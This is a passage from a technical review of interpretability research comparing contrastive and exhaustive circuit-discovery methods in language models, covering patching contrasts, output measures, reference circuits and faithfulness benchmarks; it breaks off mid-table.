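Ferrando and Voita traced information flow routes on the original prompts and on contrast prompts, and counted how often each head was active, with at least one connection above the importance threshold. The heads that Hanna and colleagues had identified were among the most active on the original prompts. These heads were about as active when the start year ended in 01, but became less important when it ended in 00. Ferrando and Voita explain that a model still has to compare numbers after 01, because 00 would not be a valid answer, but does not have to after 00. They conclude that patching is fragile and subjective, because its results vary with the template a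 person chooses.

They also write that the 01 result contradicts the original study, but the two studies measured different things. A head that carries the start year is active on both prompts, but it carries 32 on one and 01 on the other. Swapping its output can therefore change the prediction greatly even if its activity stays the same. Similarly, the toy model's repetition head makes equally strong contributions of 3 and −3, but its contrastive effect is 6.

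The 00 result is harder to interpret because of how GPT-2 splits numbers into tokens. Hanna and colleagues excluded years such as 1700 because GPT-2 treats them as a single token. With normal tokenisation, the 00 prompt is one token shorter than the clean prompt and has no separate "00" for the heads to attend to. Forcing the split into "17" and "00" creates a token sequence that does not occur in ordinary text. Either change could reduce the heads' activity for reasons unrelated to comparing numbers. Using 00 instead of 01 hardly changes the comparison, since 98 of the 100 two-digit numbers are above 01 and 99 are above 00.

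Ferrando and Voita measured the difference between 01 and 00 with information flow routes. Their own method, like patching, therefore gives different answers with different contrasts when used to compare prompts.

A defender of patching can reply that each contrast corresponds to a different question, so the answers should differ. The 01 contrast identifies what makes the model favour years above 32 rather than years above 01. That includes components that carry or use the start year, but the effect of a component that only recognises a span of years cancels out. To find the components that make the model compare years at all, a researcher would need a contrast prompt on which the model makes no comparison. Two people who applied the same contrast, method and measure to the same model would get the same scores, so neither result is subjective in that sense.

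This reply is convincing if the researcher knows everything the contrast changes. Using 00 changes the tokenisation as well as the number, so the experiment no longer isolates the comparison. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the prompt pairs can also give dramatically different circuits for what people consider the same task. The criticism therefore applies mainly to calling the result "the greater-than circuit" without naming the contrast, and less to the scores.

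### Noise and word replacement

Early patching studies created the contrast run in two main ways. Some added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words. Others replaced those words with similar ones of the same token length, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using denoising throughout.

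They first tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts. At the last token of the subject (the landmark, in this example), they restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, in line with an earlier hypothesis that MLPs in the early and middle layers recall facts. With word replacement, the peak almost disappeared. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, word replacement gave the sharper result.

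On IOI, they altered only the second "John", either adding noise to it or replacing it with "Mary". They averaged the results over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With probability as the measure, word replacement detected one of the three name mover heads and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Noise detected two S-inhibition heads and no name movers, but it found a duplicate token head that replacement missed. Noise made head 0.10 look harmful, although this head normally helps by detecting the repeated name.

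Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into a state unlike any it encounters on real text. On clean prompts, the name movers give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" keeps this pattern but swaps the names. With noise, the weights are 0.26 for the correct name and 0.21 for the other.

The even split alone is weak evidence of a malfunction, since even a working model should favour neither name when it has no information about who the giver is. A more informative experiment restored the values of the S-inhibition heads, which carry the information that steers the name movers away from the giver's name. This brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04 after word replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. If noise had removed only the giver's identity, restoring these heads should have worked about as well in both cases.

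The strength of the noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a model can still produce the correct answer with slightly less noise than the best-known early study used, which leaves little lost performance for a patch to restore.

Even when the corruption uses real words, the result depends on which word is replaced. When Zhang and Nanda altered the two names in the first clause instead of the second "John", almost every combination of corruption and measure found all three name movers. They think this is because replacing the second "John" with "Mary" traces either the identity or the position of the correct name. Putting new names in the first clause keeps the positions the same, so patching finds where the model processes the names themselves. They recommend trying several choices and prefer word replacement to noise wherever a suitable replacement exists.

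### Four contrasts for a protein model

The protein study *Induction Meets Biology* found much less variation. Its main model, ESM-3, predicts a hidden amino acid in a protein sequence that contains two copies of the same segment, sometimes with small differences. The model can find the answer by looking at the matching position in the other copy. Each contrast damages that other copy and leaves the one with the hidden amino acid alone. The researchers compared the circuits from four kinds of damage:

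- Replacing every amino acid with its most likely evolutionary substitute, which usually has similar chemical properties.
- Replacing half of them with the least likely substitutes.
- Shuffling their order.
- Masking all of them.

All four ways of damaging the second copy reduced accuracy far more than the same damage to a control segment, which confirms that the model relies on the second copy. For each contrast, the researchers ranked the heads and MLPs with integrated gradients and kept the smallest set that reached 85% faithfulness. Contrasts that used likely substitutes gave the smallest circuits.

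The study measured cross-recall, the fraction of one circuit's components that another circuit also contains. Most components of the compact circuits also appeared in the others, especially when the two copies of the segment differed slightly. High recall is not conclusive, because a larger circuit can contain more of a smaller one's components just by being larger. Cross-faithfulness, a stronger test, replaces everything outside a circuit found with one contrast with activations from a different contrast. All the circuits, including the compact ones, performed comparably under all four contrasts. Of the individual neurons found with likely substitutes, 83.29% were also found when the contrast shuffled the segment.

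The agreement makes sense because all four contrasts destroy the match between the two copies. Switching between them is like using a different set of new names in IOI, rather than going from changing the giver to changing the order. The contrasts differ in what else they preserve, which may explain the difference in size. A neuron that responds to a group of chemically similar amino acids will often respond the same way after a likely substitution, so it cancels out of the comparison, while shuffling or masking would change its activity.

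### Five contrast sets for steering

*CircuitSteer* changed the contrast much more radically. Its method looks for circuits of learned features that are common in one set of prompts and rare in another, so individual prompts need no partners. An edge joins two features in successive analysed layers if both are active and write in similar directions. Its score is

$$S(\text{edge}) = P(\text{edge} \mid \text{target prompts}) - P(\text{edge} \mid \text{contrast prompts})$$

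where $P$ is the fraction of prompts on which the edge is present. The method keeps the 30 highest-scoring edges and averages the directions of their features at each layer. Adding a multiple of this average to the residual stream then steers the model away from the target behaviour.

The researchers compared five contrast sets in Gemma-2-2B on two tasks, reducing toxic continuations and reducing sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion) on multiple-choice questions. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Reduction is the fall in the average toxicity score or in the probability of the sycophantic answer.

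| Contrast set | Toxicity: overlap | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New sample from the same source | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| General web text | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| New random split of the data | 0.43 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.073 |

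With general web text as the contrast, the toxicity circuit had an overlap of only 0.07 with the original circuit, but steering still reduced toxicity by 0.118. Random sampling accounts for little of this change, since circuits from two random samples of the usual data had an overlap of 0.77 in a separate test. The steering directions were more stable than the edges, with a cosine similarity of 0.60 to the originals, because averages over different features can point in similar directions.

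The contrast changed the list of edges, but successful steering on this task is only weak evidence that the mechanism stayed the same. In another experiment in *CircuitSteer*, the full method reduced toxicity in Gemma-2-2B by 0.075, and a version with random directions in place of learned features reduced it by 0.062. Two circuits can therefore both reduce toxicity without representing the same mechanism.

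The Wikipedia and web contrasts failed completely on sycophancy. The researchers attribute this to format, since the target prompts were multiple-choice questions and the contrast texts were not. An edge that is present on every multiple-choice question and never in ordinary prose gets the highest possible score, 1, but would score 0 if the contrast were other multiple-choice questions. Edges that represent the format can therefore crowd out those that represent agreement with the user when the contrast is mismatched.

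For sycophancy, the particular examples seem to matter as well as their format. A new sample of multiple-choice questions from the same source reduced sycophancy by only 0.014, below the 0.02 that the researchers treat as noise elsewhere. The new random split, with a similar edge overlap, worked as well as the original.

### Keeping the format and changing the answer

Other researchers build format checks into their methods. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, each contrast prompt makes a minimal change to remove the cue for the right answer and keeps the same number of tokens, so every position has a counterpart. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) generates contrast prompts automatically and discards any pair whose structures differ.

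The toolkit *CircuitKIT* also distinguishes contrasts that change the correct answer, such as swapping the person or place it depends on, from those that preserve it, such as paraphrasing the prompt or adding an irrelevant distraction. According to its documentation, answer-preserving contrasts are only for testing whether a finished circuit is robust, because they give attribution patching no signal for distinguishing between answers. The software logs a warning or stops with an error if someone tries to use them to discover a circuit.

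This is a sensible default, but a contrast that preserves the answer can expose a cue that the model should ignore. For example, reversing the names in the first clause kept Mary as the correct answer but exposed the toy model's order head, which changing the giver did not.

### One answer instead of another

A researcher can also compare two answers to a single prompt. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". Methods that explain this answer alone usually give most of the credit to "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit as well. Their method highlights "dog" when it compares "barking" with "crying", and "stop" when it compares "barking" with "walking".

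The following hypothetical contributions to each answer's logit show how this happens:

| Word | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| dog | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| from | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

One of their methods multiplies each word's embedding by a gradient. If $x_i$ is the embedding of word $i$ and $q(y)$ is the model's output for answer $y$, the score for a target $y_t$ and a foil $y_f$ is

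$$S(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t) - q(y_f)\big) \cdot x_i$$

Dropping $q(y_f)$ gives the ordinary score for the target alone. The prompt stays the same in both cases. Yin and Neubig use "contrastive" only for this comparison between answers, and call an explanation "counterfactual" if it changes the input to make the foil more likely.

They tested the scores on 12 kinds of grammatical choice, such as "themselves" or "herself" after "Many teenagers were helping", where "teenagers" determines the correct form. In two models, with 1.5 and 2.7 billion parameters, scores with a foil generally identified the determining word better than scores without one, which sometimes did no better than chance. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between that word and the prediction. In a user study, explanations with a foil helped people predict which of two words the model would choose.

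The grammar test somewhat favours scores that use a foil, because the researchers defined relevant evidence as whatever separates the correct form from the incorrect one. A score without a foil also credits words that call for a pronoun of any kind, and the test counts this as a mistake. The result shows that a foil helps explain a choice between two forms, but not that the other scores are wrong about what produced the word.

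### What each output measure includes

The same issue arises when researchers measure the effect of a component. Consider a hypothetical model with three possible next tokens. Without the two heads in question, the logits are 0 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 3 for "the". A name head adds 5 to both names, and a choice head adds 2 to "Mary" alone. With both heads active, the logits are 7, 5 and 3. The table shows the effect of removing each head:

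| Measure | Removing the name head | Removing the choice head |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in Mary's logit | 5 | 2 |
| Fall in Mary's logit minus John's | 0 | 2 |
| Fall in Mary's logit minus that of "the" | 5 | 2 |
| Fall in Mary's probability | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| KL divergence from the original output | 1.13 | 0.35 |

The name head ranks first on every measure except the logit difference with "John" as the foil, where its effect is zero. Its effect returns when the foil is "the". Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference between the two names for IOI because they consider such a head important for the sentence but not part of the IOI circuit.

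Probability has another weakness, which depends on the contrast prompt. In denoising, the effect is the correct answer's probability in the patched run minus its probability in the contrast run. Because a probability cannot fall below zero, a harmful component can barely lower it if it is already tiny in the contrast run.

Zhang and Nanda found this problem with the negative name movers, the two heads that work against the correct name. When the contrast replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Their detection threshold was a fall of 0.027, so they missed head 11.10, where patching lowered the probability by 0.022. When the contrast replaced all three names, the probability was only 0.0005 and neither head was detectable. The logit difference has no such floor, and they detected both heads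 with it under either contrast.

The measure can also change where an effect appears. In Zhang and Nanda's factual recall experiment with word replacement, the effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. The probability results alone would have given much stronger support to the idea that the model recalls facts at the subject's last token.

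KL divergence needs no foil because it compares all the probabilities. Zhang and Nanda consider it reasonable for circuit discovery, and it detected both negative name movers when they replaced the second "John". However, it does not distinguish choosing which name to produce from producing a name at all, as the name head's large value in the table illustrates.

For the greater-than task, the foil is all years up to the start year rather than a single token. A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect probability difference without using the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore added a second measure, cutoff sharpness, which compares only the probabilities of the years immediately after and before the start year. For a start year of 32, it is the probability of 33 minus that of 31.

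The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Hanna and colleagues gave their circuit the original prompts and the rest of the model the 01 prompts, the probability difference fell from the full model's 81.7% to 72.7%, while the sharpness of the cutoff at the start year rose from 6% to 8%.

### Combining the two choices

The correct answer to a contrast prompt is often a natural foil for the original answer, but a researcher can choose the prompt and the foil separately. Gaussian noise produces a contrast run with no correct answer of its own, so Zhang and Nanda took the foil from the word-replacement prompt. Other studies use only one of the two contrasts, or neither.

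The toy model shows what each combination measures. Suppose the order head adds 4 to the logit of whichever name comes first, the repetition head subtracts 3 from the logit of the repeated name, and the giver head adds 1 to Mary's logit when John is the giver. A name head adds 5 to both names. The contrast prompt again makes Mary the giver.

| Prompts | Measure | Order head | Repetition head | Giver head | Name head |
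|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Mary's logit | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Clean only | Mary's logit minus John's | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean minus contrast | Mary's logit | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean minus contrast | Mary's logit minus John's | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Direct logit attribution for a single token belongs in the first row. Information flow routes also use neither contrast, but they start from the whole final residual stream state rather than from one logit. IOI patching studies that measure the logit difference belong in the last row.

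The third row is less common, but *Induction Meets Biology* comes close. It compares two sequences and measures only the log probability of the correct amino acid, without choosing a particular wrong one. A log probability is not entirely free of comparison between answers, because

$$\log p(w) = \text{logit}(w) - \log \sum_v e^{\text{logit}(v)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible tokens $v$. A component that raises every logit equally therefore has no effect on it, but one that raises a few plausible answers together still can.

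The second row shows that a trace of one run can have a contrastive target. Ferrando and colleagues build such traces by subtraction. If $\Delta_w(s)$ is the amount that input word $s$ adds to the logit of the answer $w$, its score against a foil $f$ is

$$\Delta_{w-f}(s) = \Delta_w(s) - \Delta_f(s)$$

Both terms come from the same saved activations, so the foil requires no second prompt or run. In one example, GPT-2 small must predict either "has" or "have" after a long subject whose main noun is "report". The trace attributes the preference for "has" to that noun, as grammar would suggest.

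A foil removes components that affect both answers equally, but it keeps those that favour one answer on every prompt. In the toy model, the foil removes the name head, while the order head keeps its 4 points until a second prompt cancels them. Similarly, a trace of the "report" sentence would credit a component that favours "has" over "have" whatever the subject. Patching from a sentence whose subject is "reports" would cancel that component's contribution, but not the contributions of components that respond to whether the noun is singular or plural.

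## Which components the two families find on the same task

Both families have produced lists of heads for the IOI task on GPT-2 small, so the two lists can be compared directly. The contrastive list is the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found with path patching. The exhaustive list comes from Ferrando and Voita, who traced information flow routes on IOI prompts and recorded which heads appeared in them.

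### How often each head appears in the routes

Ferrando and Voita counted a head as active on a prompt if at least one of its connections passed the importance threshold, as in their greater-than experiment. The threshold here was 3% of the state the connection flows into. A head's activation frequency is the fraction of prompts on which it is active.

Most heads in the routes also belong to the patching circuit, but several that were active on almost every prompt do not. The routes are not specific to GPT-2 small, since they looked similar on both IOI and greater-than in OPT-125m, a Meta model with the same number of layers and heads.

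The counting rule is easy to meet because a head needs only one connection above the threshold. On a 14-token prompt, it has 105 possible connections, since each position can draw on itself and every earlier one. A head with a frequency near 1 therefore does something noticeable on nearly every prompt, but it may still contribute little to the answer.

### Subtracting one trace from another

To separate general-purpose heads from task-specific ones, Ferrando and Voita also traced routes on contrast prompts with three different names. They then subtracted each head's frequency on these prompts from its frequency on the IOI prompts, which removed the heads that were always active. They also found that previous token heads matter on both kinds of prompt.

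Some hypothetical frequencies show what the two separate traces add:

| Head | IOI prompts | Contrast prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Task-specific | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference alone cannot distinguish the general-purpose head from the idle one. Patching would also give both heads a score of zero if each head's output were the same on both prompts. A researcher with two traces can look back at the original columns.

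However, subtracting frequencies can remove heads that carry different information on the two prompts, because a frequency records only whether a head was active. Wang and colleagues also used contrast prompts with three new names, yet their circuit includes two previous token heads. These heads copy "John" forward on the IOI prompt and some other name on a contrast prompt. Subtraction removes them because they are equally active on both prompts, but patching can detect them because their output differs.

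The two results are compatible because copying the previous token is a general-purpose operation, and the IOI mechanism depends on its result. *APP* (2025), a paper on a faster form of path patching, similarly classes previous token heads as "context-insensitive" because their attention pattern is the same on clean and contrast prompts, but notes that such heads can still be essential to a task.

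### Overlap with reference circuits

Another way to compare methods is to score each one against a published circuit. Precision is the fraction of the components a method finds that are in the reference circuit, and recall is the fraction of the reference circuit that the method finds. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

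For example, if a method returns 40 heads and 20 of them are among the 26 in the IOI circuit, its precision is 50%, its recall is 77% and its F1 is 0.61.

Franco and colleagues used these scores to test ACC++, their single-run method for tracing what drives each head's attention. They covered IOI, greater-than and gendered pronouns, a task in which the model must choose the pronoun that fits a person's gender. ACC++ matched the older ACC, and its circuits overlapped substantially with those from patching-based methods, including ACDC, EAP and edge pruning, which trains a mask to select which edges to keep. Franco and Crovella had already found that ACC scored comparably to the same baselines.

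This is good evidence that a method without contrast prompts can recover the heads that patching finds. It is weaker evidence about exhaustive methods in general, because ACC++ has its own form of contrast, which excludes anything that raises a head's attention to all tokens equally. This removes some general-purpose contributions that information flow routes would keep.

The overlap scores are also a poor measure of circuit size. On gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small, ACC++ reduced the average graph from 114 nodes to 27, while the scores stayed comparable. A graph can shrink without any change in precision or recall if it drops only repeated appearances of the same head. Such repeats must be common in ACC's IOI graphs, because they average 205 nodes and the model has only 156 components. Because the node counts can include the same head more than once, they are not comparable with Wang and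 colleagues' 26 heads.

Contrastive methods agree well on the central heads. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), activation patching at the last position of 30 prompt pairs again gave the highest scores to heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, the three name movers. Head 10.7 had a strongly negative score, as expected from the original study, although the 2026 paper calls it a backup head rather than a negative name mover. The experiment confirms that patching results are reproducible for the last stage of the circuit. It cannot show whether the original circuit left out general-purpose heads, because their effects would cancel out in this experiment too.

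### Reference circuits as a standard

Precision and recall measure how well a method's circuit matches a reference circuit, which is assumed to be correct. The reference circuits for IOI and greater-than came from patching, so they are likely to omit any head that does the same necessary work on both prompts. A method that finds such a head therefore scores lower on precision.

The toy model shows how far the scores can move. An exhaustive trace of the clean prompt returns the order, repetition and giver heads, all of which contribute to the answer. The reference depends on the contrast prompt:

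| Contrast used for the reference | Heads in the reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the giver | Repetition, giver | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Reverse the two names | Order | 33% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Rename everyone | All three | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The trace is the same in every row. A method scored against the first reference could raise its F1 to 1 by missing the order head, which supplies half of the clean logit difference.

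Reference circuits can also contain heads that an accurate trace should omit. Eight of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit are backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues identified by ablating the main name movers. If these eight heads contributed nothing in a normal run, an accurate trace of that run would include at most 18 of the 26, a recall of 69%.

Other gaps reflect the scope of the original study. The IOI circuit has no MLPs, so any comparison has to exclude them or count them all as errors. For gendered pronouns, Franco and colleagues cite a 2023 report whose title describes its circuit as "preliminary". According to Franco and Crovella, the reference for each task and model is the first circuit reported. This rule is consistent, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of the reference circuits.

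A single reference also assumes that the model solves every prompt the same way. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt, using both orders of the names and 15 different wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups based on whether the correct name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, they formed many smaller groups based on the wording.

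The groups in GPT-2 small share many components, including name mover 9.9, but this head receives very different signals in each. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name comes second. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, this signal is unavailable, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues consider such labels suggestive rather than conclusive, but the signals differ whether or not the labels are right.

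A comparison of heads would count head 9.9 as a match in both groups and miss this difference, so two methods can agree on every head and still describe different mechanisms. Comparing heads can also miss differences between languages. The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same components on IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language.

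### Where to draw the line

Most methods score each component or connection, and a researcher then chooses the minimum score for including it in the circuit. Lowering this threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so one pair of precision and recall values describes a method at only one threshold.

Franco and colleagues consider any ACC++ threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 times uniform attention reasonable, which means 0.11 to 0.18 at the fourteenth token. Ferrando and Voita used a threshold of 0.03 to count active heads but 0.04 to draw their IOI graph.

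Other rules affect which components a circuit can include before any scoring begins. In their 2024 study of IOI, Franco and Crovella traced a head only where it put more than half of its attention on one token. They also left out attention to the first token of the prompt, which tends to receive a head's attention when the head has no useful output. Both rules make the trace easier to read, but they also exclude heads that spread their attention widely, even if those heads contribute to the answer.

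A fairer test would compare methods at the same circuit size, or over a range of sizes. Even then, including a general-purpose head would count as an error if the reference circuit omitted it.

### Circuit size in symbolic regression

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, report a large difference in circuit size between methods. They studied a transformer trained for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points. Its encoder reads the points, and its decoder writes the formula one symbol at a time. They searched the encoder for the components that lead the model to write a particular operator, such as sine, and compared three methods:

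- PATCHES, their own algorithm, samples many candidate circuits and replaces everything outside each one with average activations. An evolutionary search then favours small candidates that still produce the operator.
- Iterative patching starts with all the components and removes them one by one if performance does not fall significantly.
- The method they call direct logit attribution replaces each component on its own and ranks the components by how much the result changes. It then starts with every component replaced and restores them in order of rank until performance is high enough.

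The table gives the sizes of the sine circuits when average activations replaced the missing components. The researchers measured performance either by how often the model chose the right symbol or by that symbol's logit.

| Method | Size, judged by accuracy | Size, judged by logit |
|---|---|---|
| PATCHES | 57 | 52 |
| Iterative patching | 56 | 60 |
| "Direct logit attribution" | Almost all components | Almost all components |

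Restoring the 50 components that the third method ranked highest brought no improvement. Van Breda and Acar conclude that this kind of ranking is a poor guide to the components the model uses.

The experiment compares two ways of using replacements, one that tests whole circuits and one that tests components individually. Its result therefore does not show that patching beats an exhaustive method. Direct logit attribution in its usual sense does not involve replacements, and it would not work here because the encoder's outputs reach the logits only through the decoder.

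Testing components individually can fail when two of them can stand in for each other, because both then rank low. A circuit that lacks both will not work, and the method has to restore many higher-ranked components before it reaches one of the two.

For the last circuit, van Breda and Acar stopped restoring at the same performance thresholds they used for PATCHES. They call this choice arbitrary and note that other thresholds could give a circuit of markedly different size.

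Van Breda and Acar's comparison of replacement values is more relevant to contrastive methods. In another version of the search, the replacements came from inputs with other operators in place of sine. The sine circuits from PATCHES were larger with these replacements than with averages, at 63 components judged by accuracy and 62 by logit. One might expect them to be smaller, since such inputs share much of their content with the original. They explain that the replacements exclude the target operator, so the model needs more of its own components to preserve performance. This resembles the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. The pattern has exceptions, such as tangent judged by logit, where the circuit had 63 components with this contrast and 66 with averages.

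### Comparing scores without a reference circuit

Researchers can avoid the problems with reference circuits by applying two methods to the same model and comparing the scores directly. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) does this for two versions of a model with 1,024 attention heads, one dense and one 75% sparse. For each of nine tasks, the study counted how many of the ten heads with the highest routing scores were also among the 100 heads with the largest patching effects. Across all nine tasks, the total was 32 out of 90 for one version and 39 out of 90 for the other.

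Choosing 90 heads at random would put about 9 in the top 100, so the agreement is well above chance, but most of the selected heads were not in the top 100. The comparison with chance also makes the routing scores look somewhat better than they should, because the selected heads are concentrated in certain layers, and randomly chosen heads from those layers might overlap more with the patching results than heads chosen from the whole model.

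Patching itself gave unstable rankings in this study. The top-ten lists for the two versions had an average overlap of 0.00585 (1 means identical lists), the value that results if they share just one head across all nine tasks. The versions may well use different heads, but a reference circuit from one would be almost useless for judging a trace of the other.

Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, compared scores for words rather than components. They tested GPT-2 and BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Each model had to predict a pronoun such as "his" in short biographies containing two to six cues to the person's gender, including names, pronouns and words such as "actor". The test set has 287 texts for each number of cues.

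They scored each word in two ways, both of which change the value vector that attention heads take from that word:

- Value Zeroing sets the vector to zero and measures how far the model's representation at the pronoun's position moves. It needs no second prompt.
- Value patching takes the vector from a version of the text about a person of the opposite gender and measures the fall in the correct pronoun's probability.

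Value Zeroing and patching gave largely the same results. Both found that BERT relies mostly on the first cue and GPT-2 on later ones. The exception was GPT-2 on texts with only two cues, the person's first name and surname. There, Value Zeroing gave more weight to the surname, while patching gave more weight to the first name.

Amirzadeh and colleagues suggest that this is because a surname does not indicate gender unless the model has memorised the person. In their altered texts, the replacement surname was "Walker" or "Willinsky" for both men and women, so patching it gave the model almost no new information about which pronoun to use. The surname could still contribute a lot to the model's representation without helping it choose between "his" and "her". However, Value Zeroing measures a change in the representation, while patching measures a change in the output, so using a contrast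 may not explain the whole disagreement.

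## How well the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour

Most reference circuits came from patching, so they are a poor standard for judging exhaustive methods. Researchers can instead test a circuit's faithfulness without a reference, by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains. They have to choose a value to replace the ablated components, and that choice can favour either contrastive or exhaustive methods.

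### Faithfulness at one size

Let $m(F)$ be the full model's average logit difference on a set of prompts, $m(C)$ the average with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ the average with every component ablated. The faithfulness of the circuit is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(F) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Faithfulness is the recovery score from activation patching, applied to a whole circuit. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 matches the fully ablated one. If the full model averages 4 and the fully ablated model averages 1, a circuit that averages 3.4 has a faithfulness of (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.8.

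As with a single patch, the score can exceed 1 if the circuit omits components that work against the correct answer. Because $m$ is an average, it can also equal exactly 1 when the circuit is too confident on some prompts and not confident enough on others.

### CPR and CMD

Larger circuits are usually more faithful, so a single score depends on where the researcher draws the line. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues therefore test circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and plot faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the edges,

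$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

A higher CPR is better, while the best possible CMD is 0. CPR suits a researcher who wants to find the components that help the model with the task, so MIB computes it on circuits made of the highest-scoring edges. CMD is more useful for studying the whole mechanism, including the parts that work against the answer, so MIB computes it on circuits made of the edges with the largest absolute scores.

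Here are three hypothetical methods, tested at only three sizes and with straight lines drawn between the points:

| Method | $f$ near 0% of edges | $f$ at 50% | $f$ at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Method B has the best CPR because its circuits favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. For the same reason, it does worse than method A on CMD. Method C finds no useful circuits, and its CPR is 0.25 only because the largest "circuit" is the full model. Random circuits in MIB score close to these values.

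For any set of circuits, CMD is at least as large as the gap between CPR and 1. The two areas add up to 1 if faithfulness never exceeds 1.

### The scores of information flow routes

MIB covers IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set asks for the colour of an object and states the answer in the prompt, while the other, ARC, has school science questions. MIB tests GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each only on tasks it can do reasonably well. Every evaluation replaces the activations outside the circuit with activations from a contrast prompt.

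In information flow routes, the shares of the edges into any one component add up to 1, so they cannot be used to rank edges across the whole model. Mueller and colleagues therefore adapted the method to grow each circuit backwards from the logits, at each step adding the edge with the largest share among those that lead into the circuit so far.

The table gives CMD on the benchmark's private test set. The last column averages over all 11 task-model combinations, counting addition and subtraction as one task. "EAP-IG" is the version described earlier, which blends the input embeddings.

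| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama-3.1 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Information flow routes | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| EAP, mean activations | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| EAP, contrast activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG, contrast activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Routes do better than random circuits on average, but far worse than the contrastive methods. On IOI in Llama-3.1, they do worse than random circuits. This also holds on the public test set, where routes score 0.84 and random circuits score 0.74 (lower is better).

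An early version of the MIB paper reported a better CMD for routes on GPT-2 small. The figure for IOI on the public test set was 0.28, the same as for EAP with mean activations. This conflicts with the CPR of 0.58 in the same paper. Because shares are never negative, both measures use the same circuits, so the CMD must be at least 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. The later conference version gives 0.42, so routes no longer tie with EAP.

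### Whether the test is neutral

Mueller and colleagues replace the activations of ablated components with those from a contrast prompt, rather than with noise or constants, so that every component has a value it would have on a real prompt. They also accept, citing a 2024 paper by Miller and colleagues, that the contrast prompt largely defines the task. Contrastive methods, unlike exhaustive ones, search for the circuit that matters under exactly this replacement.

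In the toy model from the first section, the order, repetition and giver heads contribute 4, 3 and 1 on the clean prompt, and 4, −3 and 0 when Mary is the giver. An exhaustive ranking puts the order head first and the repetition head second, while a contrastive ranking puts the repetition head first and the giver head second.

| Circuit | Faithfulness with contrast activations | Faithfulness with zeros |
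|---|---|---|
| Order | 0 | 0.50 |
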